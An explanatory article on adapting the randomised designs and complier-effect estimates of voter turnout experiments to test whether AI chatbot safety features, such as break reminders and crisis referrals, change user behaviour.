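# Measuring whether AI warnings and nudges change user behaviour with the randomised designs of voter turnout experiments

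## Voter turnout experiments and the problem of measuring AI warnings

A voter turnout experiment uses a real election to test a method of getting people to vote. Researchers randomly choose part of a list of registered voters to visit, phone or mail a reminder, and they leave the rest alone. After the election, they check public records to see who voted and compare the two groups. In *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, Gerber and Green (2014) describe these trials as the largest and most fully developed body of field experiments on political participation.

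Companies that run AI chatbots now face a question much like the campaigner's. Their products show people reminders to take a break, notices that they are talking to a machine, and crisis line numbers. The question is whether these messages lead anyone to take a break or call a crisis line who would not have done so anyway.

In the autumn of 1924, the National League of Women Voters canvassed door to door and two million Boy Scouts reminded citizens of their duty to vote. Turnout rose in some states, but the political scientist Harold Gosnell concluded that nobody knew how much of the rise came from the publicity. He then mailed get-out-the-vote notices in Chicago and checked the voting records afterwards, though it is unclear whether he chose the recipients at random. Samuel Eldersveld randomised by household in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and published the results in 1956, but few scholars took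 up the method. According to Gerber and Green, no major political science journal published a field experiment on any subject during the 1990s, and the modern series of trials began with the one they conducted in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1998.

### Random assignment and chance error

Before New Haven, most scholars of turnout worked from surveys. Steven Rosenstone and John Mark Hansen, in an influential book of 1993, used the American National Election Study, which asks people whether a party contacted them and whether they voted. They estimated that contact raised turnout by about ten percentage points. (A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points, though it is also a 25% increase.)

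Gerber and Green give two main reasons to distrust the ten points. Campaigns hold records of who voted in the past and commonly go after the people who tend to vote. Survey answers are also unreliable, and people who wrongly report having met a campaigner are more likely to report wrongly that they voted. The first of these problems is selection bias, and it has an exact form. Let Y₁ be whether a person votes if a campaign contacts them, and Y₀ whether the same person votes if it does not. Only one of the two ever happens. Write E[ ] for an average over the group named after the bar. Then:

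E[Y₁ | contacted] − E[Y₀ | not contacted] = (E[Y₁ | contacted] − E[Y₀ | contacted]) + (E[Y₀ | contacted] − E[Y₀ | not contacted])

The first bracket on the right is the effect of contact on the people who were contacted. The second is the selection bias, meaning the gap that would have existed with no campaign. In an invented example, 70% of contacted people vote and 50% of the others do. If 66% of the contacted people would have voted anyway, contact raised their turnout by four percentage points and the other sixteen points are selection bias. The survey measures only the total gap of twenty points, and a larger survey would estimate that total more precisely without separating the two parts.

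In a randomised turnout experiment, a computer randomly chooses whom the canvassers will try to visit, and the people it leaves out form the control group. Because assignment is random, the two groups are on average the same in voting history, age, interest in politics and even traits that nobody measured. The control group's turnout is therefore a fair estimate of what the other group's turnout would have been without the campaign.

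The difference in turnout between the two groups is only an estimate of the effect of canvassing. Suppose 46% of 10,000 people assigned to canvassing vote, against 44% of 10,000 people in the control group. The estimated effect is two percentage points, but another random draw from the same list might have given 1.4 or 2.9. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For turnout rates p₁ and p₀ in groups of n₁ and n₀ people, it is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1−p₀)/n₀), which here is 0.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.6 to 3.4 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the same two-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval from −2.4 to 6.4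 points, which includes both a large increase in turnout and a decrease.

Some early turnout trials were very small. Before the 1984 presidential election, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues took 60 Ohio State undergraduates and had 32 of them, chosen at random, say that they would vote the next day. This appeared to raise turnout by more than 20 percentage points, over twice the usual drop of about 10 points between a presidential and a midterm election. With groups of 32 and 28, the standard error is roughly 12 points, so a trial of that size can hardly detect any effect smaller than the one it reported.

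### Safety interventions in deployed AI products

A safety intervention is a feature of a deployed AI product meant to make users act more safely. The simplest is the break reminder, which OpenAI began showing during long ChatGPT sessions on 4 August 2025. *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break* (Kumar, 2025) reports that the message mentions that the user has been chatting for a while and includes the question "is this a good time for a break?" OpenAI said it would keep tuning when and how the reminders appear. Such changes are ordinary product practice, but they make the reminders harder to evaluate, because the reminder people saw in August may not be the one they saw in December.

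A year later OpenAI built a stronger set for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that turns on automatically for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. It has break reminders, cues that identify ChatGPT as AI, cautions about uploading private or sensitive images, and prompts that steer a teenager who seems to be taking shortcuts on homework towards a study mode. The break reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Parents and teenagers can also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. Because quiet hours block use, measuring their effect is different from measuring the effect of a nudge, which users can ignore.

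Anthropic took a more voluntary approach with its chatbot Claude. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (July 2026) presents the Reflect dashboard, which summarises a person's use over the past one to twelve months. It periodically shows them a question, such as what they want to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. Users can also set quiet hours there or schedule a nudge after a certain amount of time, and they can dismiss both. The feature is in beta and works only for people who have Claude's memory turned on and who open the settings to find it.

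Crisis referrals are for rarer and graver moments. ChatGPT shows local helpline numbers to users who talk about suicide or self-harm, and in May 2026 it gained a further layer, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out step by step:

- An adult user nominates one other adult in the settings, and that person has to accept the invitation within a week.
- If automated monitoring later picks up talk of self-harm that looks serious, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
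- A small team of trained reviewers reads the case and decides whether to send the contact a brief alert, without any transcript.

The process can fail at any of these steps. A user in crisis may never have opened the settings, the friend may ignore the invitation, the monitoring may miss the conversation, or the reviewers may decide not to send an alert.

### What the law requires

Other notices are required by law. New York's rule on AI companions has been in force since 5 November 2025. Under New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The rule covers adults as well as minors and doesn't mention breaks. A separate section of the same law requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts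 to crisis services. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), State Assembly member Alex Bores argued that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as a person, and that interrupting them keeps them from growing more attached. A trial could test whether the reminders have this effect.

California's law, SB 243, is narrower. It requires a notice every three hours that suggests a break and states that the chatbot is not human, but only for users the operator knows are minors, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the operator must give everyone else a notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing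 with an AI system. In McCann FitzGerald's reading in *One Month to Go*, the exception is where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The article does not require a notice every three hours or a suggestion to take a break.

*AI Chatbots* (2026), from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counts 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, several of them modelled on California's. The US House of Representatives has passed a bill that would require break reminders for minors after three hours. Two Virginia bills proposed a pop-up every 30 minutes reminding users that the chatbot is not human, while JCOTS suggests break reminders every two hours for all users. OpenAI's interval for teenagers is 90 minutes. JCOTS cites no trial that would favour any of these intervals over another.

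None of the provisions in New York, California or the EU obliges a company to show that its notices change what users do. California comes closest, because operators there must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the report includes the number of crisis referrals. That number counts how often a referral message appeared, but not how many people rang the line or how many of them would have rung it without the message. The provisions that JCOTS finds in most state proposals include reports on safety metrics and adverse incidents, but no test of the reminders.

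JCOTS acknowledges that legislators are acting on "untested policy solutions", but recommends going ahead and reviewing the reported data after a year. It argues that waiting for conclusive science on social media mostly gave the companies more time. That is a reasonable case for acting early, but early legislation makes the effect of the notices harder to measure, because once every user must get the same notice from the same day, there is no control group.

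### How break reminders came to ChatGPT

The idea of nudging ChatGPT users to take a break is older than the feature that does it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that in the autumn of 2024 safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. The researchers wanted to learn about a new, more humanlike voice mode, but voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

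This gave the safety researchers the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and three employees told the reporters that some of their colleagues faulted the study for its small size and lack of rigour. The company did not act on the suggestion at the time. The findings came out in March 2025, and the break reminders followed in August, after reports that some users had fared badly.

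The doubters had a point, because nobody assigned the heavy users to be heavy users, and a person may well talk to a chatbot for hours because they are already lonely or unwell. This is the same selection bias as in the turnout surveys. The sample is also too small to reliably detect an effect of one or two percentage points. If researchers split 981 people into halves and count a behaviour that about half of people show, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points.

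These objections concern whether heavy use does harm, and they have little bearing on whether to try a reminder. OpenAI could have shown a reminder in a random half of long sessions and compared what people did next. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the trial would have been large, and random assignment would have answered the complaint about rigour.

### Why the effects are hard to see

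Such a trial would still have faced difficulties familiar to turnout researchers. One is that the message often doesn't reach people. Canvassers knock when nobody is home. Similarly, a user who logs off after twenty minutes never sees a reminder set for the third hour, and an alert to a trusted contact depends on a chain of earlier steps.

The people a canvass reaches also differ from those it misses. Someone who answers the door may be more settled in the neighbourhood and more likely to vote anyway. With chatbots, this bias can make a reminder look either better or worse than it is. ChatGPT's break reminder goes to people in long sessions, who are probably often the heavy users with the worst outcomes in the 2024 study, so a plain comparison of reminded and unreminded users would tend to make the reminder look harmful. Claude's scheduled nudge goes to people who turned it on in the settings.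 They already want to cut down, so the same comparison would overstate the nudge's benefit. An evaluator still cannot assume that a bad result is only bias, because there is a serious case that some reminders do harm.

The average effect also shrinks when a message reaches only some of the people assigned to get it. Suppose a conversation at the door raises turnout by eight points among the people who have one, and canvassers talk to a quarter of their list. Turnout across the whole list then rises by two points. Now suppose one ChatGPT user in a hundred gets a break reminder in a given week, and the reminder persuades one in ten of those to stop sooner. The change across all users is a tenth of a percentage point. For a behaviour that about half of people show, an experiment with 10,000 people in each group has a standard error of around 0.7 points, seven times the effect. Comparing only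 the people the message reached with the whole control group would bring back the selection bias that random assignment removed, because the control group still includes people the message would have missed.

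## Estimating the effect of contact when only the attempt is random

In New Haven in 1998, Gerber and Green randomly chose which doors their canvassers knocked on, but they couldn't control who answered. They compared turnout among everyone the canvassers tried to visit, including people who were out, with turnout among everyone the canvassers left alone. They then divided the difference by the share of the first group that the canvassers spoke to. Justifying this division takes some algebra and five assumptions.

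### Turnout among the people canvassers reached and missed

Gerber and Green started from the city's list of registered voters and kept about 30,000 people who lived in households with one or two voters. They drew households at random, separately for visits, phone calls and postcards, so some households got more than one kind of message. The canvassers were mostly graduate students paid $20 an hour (Gerber and Green, 1999, *Does canvassing increase voter turnout?*). They worked in pairs on the four weekends before the election and stopped at five o'clock, when it got dark. The appeal took half a minute at most and gave one of three reasons to vote: that politicians pay attention to neighbourhoods that turn out, that voting is a civic duty, or that the election might be close.

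Gerber and Green (2000), in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, published the results of the whole experiment. For the visits, they were:

| Group | People | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned to canvassing | 5,794 | 47.2% |
| Assigned and reached | 1,615 | 59.0% |
| Assigned but missed | 4,179 | about 42.6% |
| Control | 23,586 | 44.8% |

(The figure for the people canvassers missed follows from the two rows above it.)

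One way to measure the effect of a conversation is to compare people who had one with people who didn't. Turnout was 59.0% among the people the canvassers reached and 44.5% among everyone else (the control group and the people they missed), a gap of 14.5 percentage points. The turnout surveys use the same comparison. According to Gerber and Green's 1999 report, Eldersveld also used it in Ann Arbor, although he had a random control group available.

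The people the canvassers missed voted less than the control group, although an unanswered knock is unlikely to keep anyone from voting. The likely reason is that canvassing split the assigned group in two. The people who opened the door were already more likely to vote, so the people left over were less likely to. The control group was never split this way and still contains both kinds of people in the same proportions as the whole assigned group, so neither part is comparable with it. Bowers, Coppock and Colhoun, in *Getting Out the Vote*, a summary of later work on the same experiment, note that the people who answered the door or the phone were older than the others and had voted more in the past.

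The phone calls are a clearer example. People assigned to get a call voted slightly less than people who were not. Imai (2005), in *Do Get-Out-the-Vote Calls Reduce Turnout?*, calculated the difference from the original data as 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.7. Yet 60.7% of the people the callers reached voted, about 16 points above turnout in the canvassing control group, and that figure alone would make the calls look more effective than the visits. Gerber and Green concluded that the calls had not raised turnout, but not that they had reduced it. On that reading, turnout was high among the people reached because people who answer the phone were more likely to vote anyway. The phone data later turned out to contain errors, and the end of this section covers the dispute over them.

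### Dividing by the contact rate

Suppose every registered voter is either reachable, meaning that they would talk to a canvasser who came to the door, or unreachable. Let c be the reachable share. Reachable people vote at the rate V₁ if a canvasser talks to them and V₀ if nobody does. Unreachable people vote at the rate U either way, because they never have the conversation. Random assignment puts the same mix of people in both groups, apart from chance, so:

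turnout in the assigned group = c × V₁ + (1 − c) × U

turnout in the control group = c × V₀ + (1 − c) × U

The unreachable people contribute the same amount to both lines, so subtracting the second from the first removes them. This leaves c × (V₁ − V₀), the share of people who are reachable multiplied by the effect of a conversation on them. Canvassers reached 1,615 of the 5,794 people in the assigned group, so the share is 27.9%. The gap in turnout was 2.43 points, so the effect of a conversation was 2.43 / 0.279, or 8.7 points.

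Researchers can work out the turnout of control-group members who would have opened the door, even without knowing who they are. If 72.1% of the control group were unreachable and voted at a rate of 42.6%, the reachable ones must have voted at about 50.3% for the whole group's turnout to be 44.8%. The 14.5-point gap in the naive comparison therefore consists of 8.7 points of effect and 5.8 points of selection bias. The selection bias is the difference between the 50.3% of reachable people who would have voted anyway and the 44.5% turnout of everyone the canvassers didn't speak to. Researchers can also find the reachable controls directly by sending canvassers to them with an unrelated message. Turnout researchers call the people who get this message a placebo group.

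The general version needs three terms. The intent-to-treat effect (ITT) is the difference in outcome between everyone assigned to the intervention and everyone assigned to control, here 2.43 points. The uptake rate, which turnout researchers call the contact rate, is the share of the assigned group who receive the intervention, minus any share of the control group who do. Here it is 27.9%, because no control household got a visit. The complier average causal effect (CACE) is the average effect of receipt on compliers, the people who receive the intervention if assigned to it and do not receive it otherwise. If Z stands for assignment (1 or 0), D for receipt and Y for the outcome, then:

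ITT = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

uptake rate = E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]

CACE = ITT / uptake rate

The choice between the ITT and the CACE depends on the decision. A campaign that wants to know what it gains by sending canvassers down a list of names needs the ITT, because its canvassers will fail to reach some people next time too. Someone who wants to know whether a conversation persuades people needs the CACE. Imai accused Gerber and Green of mixing the two in their comparison of visits with postcards. Gerber and Green had assumed that everyone who was sent a postcard received and read it, so their estimate for mail was an ITT (1.7 points for three postcards), which they compared with a CACE for visits. The postcards look much less weak beside the ITT for visits, which was 2.4 points.

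### The standard error of the corrected estimate

Dividing by the uptake rate increases the standard error by the same factor as the estimate. The standard error of the 2.43-point gap, calculated from the formula for the difference between two turnout rates, is about 0.73 points. Dividing that by 0.279 gives 2.6 points, the standard error Gerber and Green reported for the 8.7-point estimate. The 95% interval is roughly 1.0 to 3.9 points for the ITT and 3.6 to 13.8 points for the CACE.

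*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook by the statistician Peng Ding, gives a slightly more exact method. The analyst subtracts the estimated effect from the outcome of each person who received the treatment, finds the standard error of the difference between the two groups' adjusted outcomes, and divides it by the uptake rate. The simpler version makes it easier to see that the interval for the CACE includes zero whenever the interval for the ITT does. Dividing by the uptake rate restates the same evidence as an effect per conversation and adds no new evidence that the treatment works.

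This is a serious limit for interventions that reach few people. For the break reminder, which one user in a hundred sees, an ITT with a standard error of 0.7 points becomes a CACE with a standard error of 70 points. Economists call this the weak instrument problem. When the uptake rate is close to zero, small errors in it also change the ratio greatly, and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable.

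The uptake rate must also be accurate. Gerber and Green's 1999 report on the same canvass listed 4,509 people assigned to visits and 1,605 reached. The 2000 article had 1,285 more people in the assigned group but only ten more reached. The gap in turnout barely changed (2.25 points in 1999, 2.43 in 2000), but the contact rate fell from 35.6% to 27.9%. The estimated effect of a conversation therefore rose from 6.3 points to 8.7, mostly because more people were counted as assigned. A campaign would need about sixteen conversations to gain one vote under the first estimate, and eleven or twelve under the second.

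### Assignment as an instrumental variable

Gerber and Green took the division from a method that economists had used for decades. An instrumental variable is something that shifts the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. *Instrumental Variables* (2014), a review by the economist Guido Imbens, gives the example of the price of whiting at the Fulton fish market in New York. Comparing expensive days with cheap days doesn't show how buyers respond to the price, because the price depends on how many buyers turn up. Storms at sea make fish scarcer and more expensive but don't affect demand for it. On stormy days the logarithm of the price was 0.34 higher and the logarithm of the quantity sold was 0.36 lower. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −1.08 before rounding, so a 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 1.1%.

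In the New Haven experiment, random assignment is the instrument, as storms are when estimating demand. The effect of contact is the change in turnout divided by the change in contact, just as the slope of demand is the change in quantity divided by the change in price. Random assignment is a better instrument than weather because the researchers know how the assignment was made.

Analysts usually carry out the division with two regressions, a procedure called two-stage least squares. The first regression predicts receipt from assignment:

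D = a + b × Z + error

The second predicts the outcome from the receipt that the first one predicted, written D̂:

Y = d + e × D̂ + error

With one random assignment and nothing else in the equations, e is exactly the ITT divided by the uptake rate. In New Haven, D̂ takes only two values, zero for everyone in the control group and 0.279 for everyone assigned to canvassing. The regression line passes through the average turnout at each value, so it rises by 2.43 points over a distance of 0.279, and its slope is 8.7 points. (An analyst who runs the two regressions separately gets the right slope but the wrong standard error, so it is better to use a routine that does both.)

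Regression is useful when there are other variables to adjust for. Past voting predicts turnout very well, so adding it to both equations removes some of the chance variation. Gerber and Green also used regression for the phone calls because assignment to calls was correlated with assignment to postcards. Without an adjustment, the estimated effect of the calls would have included some of the effect of the postcards.

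### Compliers and the five assumptions

Dividing people into reachable and unreachable works for canvassing, but it is too simple for an experiment in which some of the control group get the treatment anyway. Imbens and Joshua Angrist solved the general problem in the 1990s. The summary of *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) states that a valid instrument identifies a meaningful average effect only with one further condition on how the instrument changes people's behaviour. Angrist and Imbens called the effect identified this way a local average treatment effect, which is another name for the CACE.

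With Donald Rubin, Angrist and Imbens later sorted people into four types by what they would do under each assignment. Compliers receive the treatment if assigned to it and not otherwise. Never-takers don't receive it under either assignment, always-takers receive it under both, and defiers do the opposite of what they are assigned. Researchers can't tell which type most people are, because they observe each person under only one assignment. In New Haven, the never-takers were the people who were out or wouldn't talk. There were no always-takers or defiers, because Gerber and Green sent no canvassers to the control group, so the compliers were the reachable people.

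Angrist, Imbens and Rubin listed the assumptions behind the division in 1996:

1. There is no interference, so one person's assignment does not change whether another person receives the treatment or what that other person does. In New Haven, a woman who heard the canvasser might have talked her husband into voting.
2. Assignment is random. This is the only one of the five that the experimenter can guarantee, and the ITT needs it too.
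3. Assignment affects the outcome only through receipt, which is the exclusion restriction. If canvassers had left a leaflet at every house where nobody answered, the missed people would no longer be untouched, and the division would attribute the leaflet's effect to the conversations.
4. Assignment changes receipt for at least some people, so the uptake rate is not zero. Otherwise there is nothing to divide by.
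5. Nobody avoids the treatment because they were assigned to it. This is monotonicity, and it rules out defiers.

The algebra for four types is much the same as for two. The ITT is the average effect of assignment across the types, weighted by their shares of the population. Assignment doesn't change what always-takers and never-takers receive, so by the exclusion restriction it doesn't change their outcomes, and monotonicity rules out defiers. The ITT is therefore the share of compliers multiplied by the effect on compliers. The same steps show that assignment raises the rate of receipt by the share of compliers, so dividing the ITT by that increase gives the CACE.

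Imbens calls the exclusion restriction the most critical of the assumptions and usually the most controversial. Monotonicity, which rules out defiers, gets less attention, but without it the division can give a wrong answer. Suppose a treatment helps everyone who takes it. Compliers are 30% of the population and gain 10 points each, while defiers are 10% and gain 30 points each. Assignment gives the treatment to the compliers and takes it away from the defiers, so the ITT is 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 0, and the estimated effect is also zero. A canvass can't have defiers, because a control household has no way to get the visit.

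Even when all five assumptions hold, the 8.7 points apply only to people who would talk to a canvasser on a weekend afternoon. Imai calculated that, without assumptions about the people who never opened the door, the New Haven data are consistent with an average effect of visits on all registered voters anywhere between a fall of 27.9 points and a rise of 43.9.

### Encouragement designs

An encouragement design randomises an offer or prompt to take a treatment and lets people choose whether to take it. Ding traces the idea to Marvin Zelen in 1979, Donald Powers and Spencer Swinton in 1984, and Paul Holland in 1986. The design suits treatments that researchers cannot impose or withhold.

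Imbens's example is an experiment by McDonald, Hiu and Tierney, published in 1992, on whether flu vaccination keeps people out of hospital. Refusing anyone the vaccine would have been hard to defend, so the researchers sent letters to a random selection of doctors, reminding them that the flu season was coming and encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. Patients of the other doctors could still get the vaccine, and many did. From the counts that Imbens reprints for 2,861 patients, each step of the calculation can be redone:

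- Of the 1,472 patients whose doctors got a letter, 30.8% had the vaccine, against 18.9% of the other 1,389. The uptake rate is the difference, 11.8 points.
- Flu-related illness put 7.8% of the letter group in hospital, against 9.3% of the control group. The ITT is a fall of about 1.5 points.
- Dividing one by the other gives a CACE of −12.5 points.

Simply comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated patients gives a very different answer. In each group 8.5% of patients went to hospital, so the vaccine seems to have done nothing. But the patients who were vaccinated without any letter to their doctor were probably in worse health than most, since 11.4% of them went to hospital. Selection therefore hid any benefit of the vaccine, whereas in New Haven it made canvassing look more effective than it was.

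The estimate of −12.5 points is very imprecise. Its standard error is close to 9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −30 to +5, and even that is too narrow because the calculation treats the letters as if they had been assigned to each patient separately. The estimate also implies a slightly negative hospitalisation rate among vaccinated compliers, which is impossible. The letters changed the vaccination status of only about one patient in eight, which is too few to estimate a vaccine's effect on a rare outcome precisely.

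Canvassing experiments use the same formula but are not encouragement designs in this strict sense, only in a looser one that counts an unanswered knock as an offer. The flu letter encouraged a treatment that both groups could get, and the doctor and patient decided whether to use it. A canvasser brings the treatment to the door, the control group cannot get it, and whether a voter receives it depends largely on whether they are at home.

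Both kinds of design have counterparts among AI products. Claude's scheduled nudge is voluntary, so an evaluator could randomise invitations to try it. That would be a true encouragement design, in which some of the control group would turn the nudge on without an invitation. ChatGPT's break reminder is closer to canvassing, because OpenAI decides who is eligible for it and users in the control group can't turn it on themselves.

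### The dispute over the phone calls

Imai, then a graduate student, discovered the errors in the phone data by checking whether the New Haven groups were consistent with random assignment. People in single-voter households were more likely to be assigned a call if they had not voted in the previous election. He estimated that such a pattern had about a one in 300 million chance of arising if assignment had followed the published procedure.

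Imai sent a draft to Gerber and Green. They checked their records and found that the phone bank had mixed up one of their two lists with a list for another experiment in West Haven, so some New Haven voters had got a call asking them to give blood. Gerber and Green retracted some of the published numbers and posted corrected data. Imai tested the corrected data too, and found the imbalance even less likely to have arisen by chance, at about one in 2 billion.

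Imai also argued that Gerber and Green had compared the wrong people. Over 40% of the voters in the sample were assigned to more than one kind of message, so the "control group" for visits included people who had got calls or postcards. He compared people assigned only to a visit with people assigned to nothing, and on the corrected data he estimated that a conversation raised turnout by 12.9 points (standard error 3.9). Using the same method, he estimated the effect of a phone call at −3.1 points (standard error 5.9). His comparison is cleaner but discards most of the sample. Gerber and Green's comparison is also legitimate where each kind of message was assigned by a separate draw, because both groups then contain the same mix of calls and postcards. It estimates the effect of a visit averaged over that mix. Chance could plausibly explain the difference between their estimate of 8.7 points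 and his of 12.9.

The main disagreement was over how to analyse the phone calls. Imai thought the randomisation had failed, so he set it aside and used matching, which pairs each person who received a call with someone who didn't but has the same recorded characteristics, and then compares their turnout. In New Haven, these characteristics were age, party, household size, ward and voting in 1996. Imai matched people using a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. He estimated that calls raised turnout by about five percentage points.

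Matching can only balance what is in the records. A voter file lists past votes, but not whether someone is ill this month, has just left town or never answers the phone, and all of these affect both whether they vote and whether a caller reaches them. If two people have the same age and voting history but only one picks up the phone, that difference is a clue that they will behave differently on election day.

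The dispute therefore depended on whether the randomisation had failed, which Ben Hansen and Jake Bowers examined independently. According to a summary by Bowers and colleagues, Gerber and Green had assigned whole households, but the earlier tests treated each voter as a separate draw. People in the same household tend to resemble each other, so ignoring households can make an ordinary chance imbalance look alarming. Using a test that accounted for households, Hansen and Bowers found no evidence that the randomisation had failed. Using the random assignment, they found that visits raised turnout and calls had no discernible effect. Bowers was summarising his own work, but he had no stake in the original experiment.

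Gerber and Green had a stake, but they answered with new data as well as arguments. *Correction to Gerber and Green (2000), Replication of Disputed Findings* (Gerber and Green, 2005) reports that repairing the data errors left their substantive findings unchanged. They also repeated the experiment, and again found no effect from the calls when they used the random assignment and the same upward bias when they used Imai's method. In another article that year, Gerber and Green (2005) reported on experiments before the 1998 and 2002 elections that covered more than a million people, and again found calls from commercial phone banks ineffective. Imai was right to check the data and right that they were faulty. His five-point effect is much harder to defend, because it would have to exist in New Haven but not in far larger trials of the same kind of call.

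Arceneaux, Gerber and Green (2006) tested matching directly, using a large voter mobilisation experiment. They first estimated the effect of contact with random assignment as the instrument. They then ignored the randomisation and compared the people reached with similar people who were not. Since the experimental estimate is trustworthy, any gap between the two is error in the matching estimate. The experimental analysis showed no effect from brief paid phone calls, while matching produced a large increase in turnout, even though the researchers had plenty of information about each voter.

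An AI company's logs are far richer than a voter file. They record how long each user has spent on the product, at what hours and often on what subjects, and matching on them would probably remove more of the bias than matching on age and party did. But a quarrel or a lost job that appears nowhere in the earlier logs can lead to a long session on a particular night and also affect when the user stops. The company could find out how much bias remains only by running a randomised trial of the same reminder and comparing the two estimates, as Arceneaux and his co-authors did with the phone calls.

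## Defining assignment, receipt and behaviour for an AI safety intervention

Dividing the ITT by the uptake rate works only if the evaluator knows who received the intervention. In New Haven, receipt was clear because a canvasser had either spoken to the voter or hadn't. It is less clear for an on-screen warning, which may load in a window the user has already left, or which the user may close unread, or read and carry on. Before the trial, the evaluator has to write down which of these events counts as receipt and which later action counts as the behaviour. The choice can change the estimate by a factor of two or three, so anyone who makes it after seeing the data can pick the more flattering number.

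### Delivery, receipt and adherence

Nickerson (2005), in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*, separates three stages at which a treatment can fail. Delivery is the researcher's ability to distribute the treatment accurately, receipt is the subject's ability to receive it, and adherence is whether the subject then does what the treatment requires. At the door these happen together. The appeal lasts a few seconds, so the voter has little chance not to hear it, and there is nothing further to do except vote, which is the outcome. One number, the contact rate, covers the whole process. Nickerson expected other kinds of field experiment to be more complicated, and AI products are:

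| Stage | Canvassing | Break pop-up | Crisis referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | Canvasser speaks to the voter | Pop-up appears on the screen | Helpline number appears in the chat |
| Receipt | Voter hears the appeal | User notices and reads it | User notices and reads it |
| Adherence | Nothing further to do | User stops chatting | User contacts the helpline |

A phone bank can distinguish failures of delivery from failures of receipt. Before Boston's 2001 mayoral election, volunteers planned to call 3,577 registered voters, but too few volunteers turned up and they tried only 1,209 numbers. They reached the right person at 55% of those. The untried numbers were failures of delivery, and the unanswered calls were failures of receipt. Because the volunteers had worked down a randomly ordered list, the people they never called were a random sample, so Nickerson could move them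 into the control group. This kept the uptake rate, the share of the treatment group reached, at 55% instead of 19%. He could not have moved the people who didn't pick up, since they probably differed from the people who did.

The same rule applies to software. If a company switches a reminder on for its assigned users in random order and stops halfway, the users it never got to can join the control group. Users who missed the reminder because they hadn't updated the app or had logged off early have to stay in the assigned group.

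### Where receipt begins

Suppose a company assigns 10,000 users to a break reminder. The reminder appears for 1,000 of them, 300 read it, and 30 stop chatting because of it. The ITT is 0.3 percentage points. If receipt means the reminder appeared, the uptake rate is 10% and the CACE is 3 points. If receipt means the user read it, the uptake rate is 3% and the CACE is 10 points.

The higher figure is right only if the reminder had no effect on people who didn't read it. If 10 of the 30 stopped because the box interrupted them, without reading it, then readers account for only 20 of the stops. The effect on readers is 6.7 points, and the division overstates it by half. This violates the exclusion restriction, because assignment affected some people without receipt. The lower figure doesn't depend on this assumption, because it is the average effect of showing the reminder, across users who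 read it and users who didn't.

The evaluator should set receipt at the earliest event that could affect the person, which for a pop-up is its appearance on the screen. The company can log that event without asking the user anything, and it can also log when the pop-up would have appeared for control users (a shadow trigger). Setting receipt at the last stage can make the estimate meaningless. If "treated" meant "stopped chatting" and the outcome was also stopping, the estimated effect would be 100 percentage points by definition.

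Memory is an imperfect test of whether someone received a message. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a survey experiment in the US and UK that varied whether a political campaign's outreach came from AI or humans and whether it aimed to persuade or inform. As a robustness check, the study used random assignment as an instrument for the version people thought they had seen. In the US, 95% of people in the AI version identified it correctly, but only 65% in the human version did. In the UK, only 54% recognised the informational version.

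Dividing by 0.54 nearly doubles an estimate. But the recognition questions came at the end of a long survey, so some respondents had probably read the text, reacted to it and forgotten the detail. Counting them as unreached attributes their reactions to the people who remembered.

Replies and reading time have a different fault, which is that the message itself influences them. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), a field experiment on saving household resources, 69.7% of the people who got messages personalised by a language model opened at least one report and replied at least once, compared with 57.1% and 58.2% in the other two groups. An evaluator who compared only the people who replied would be comparing 70% of one group with 58% of another, and the extra people are probably less keen than the rest. Reading time would rank the groups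 differently, because the personalised group had shorter sessions (1.58 minutes) than one of the other groups (1.90 minutes).

### Messages pushed at the user

Banners and pop-ups appear whether or not the user asked for them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the break reminder with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI could log a click on either, but neither ends the session. A user who takes the advice may just close the window, as may a user who was leaving anyway and never noticed the pop-up, and the log would look the same for both. Clicks are therefore a poor record of receipt and of adherence, and the appearance of the pop-up is a better record of receipt.

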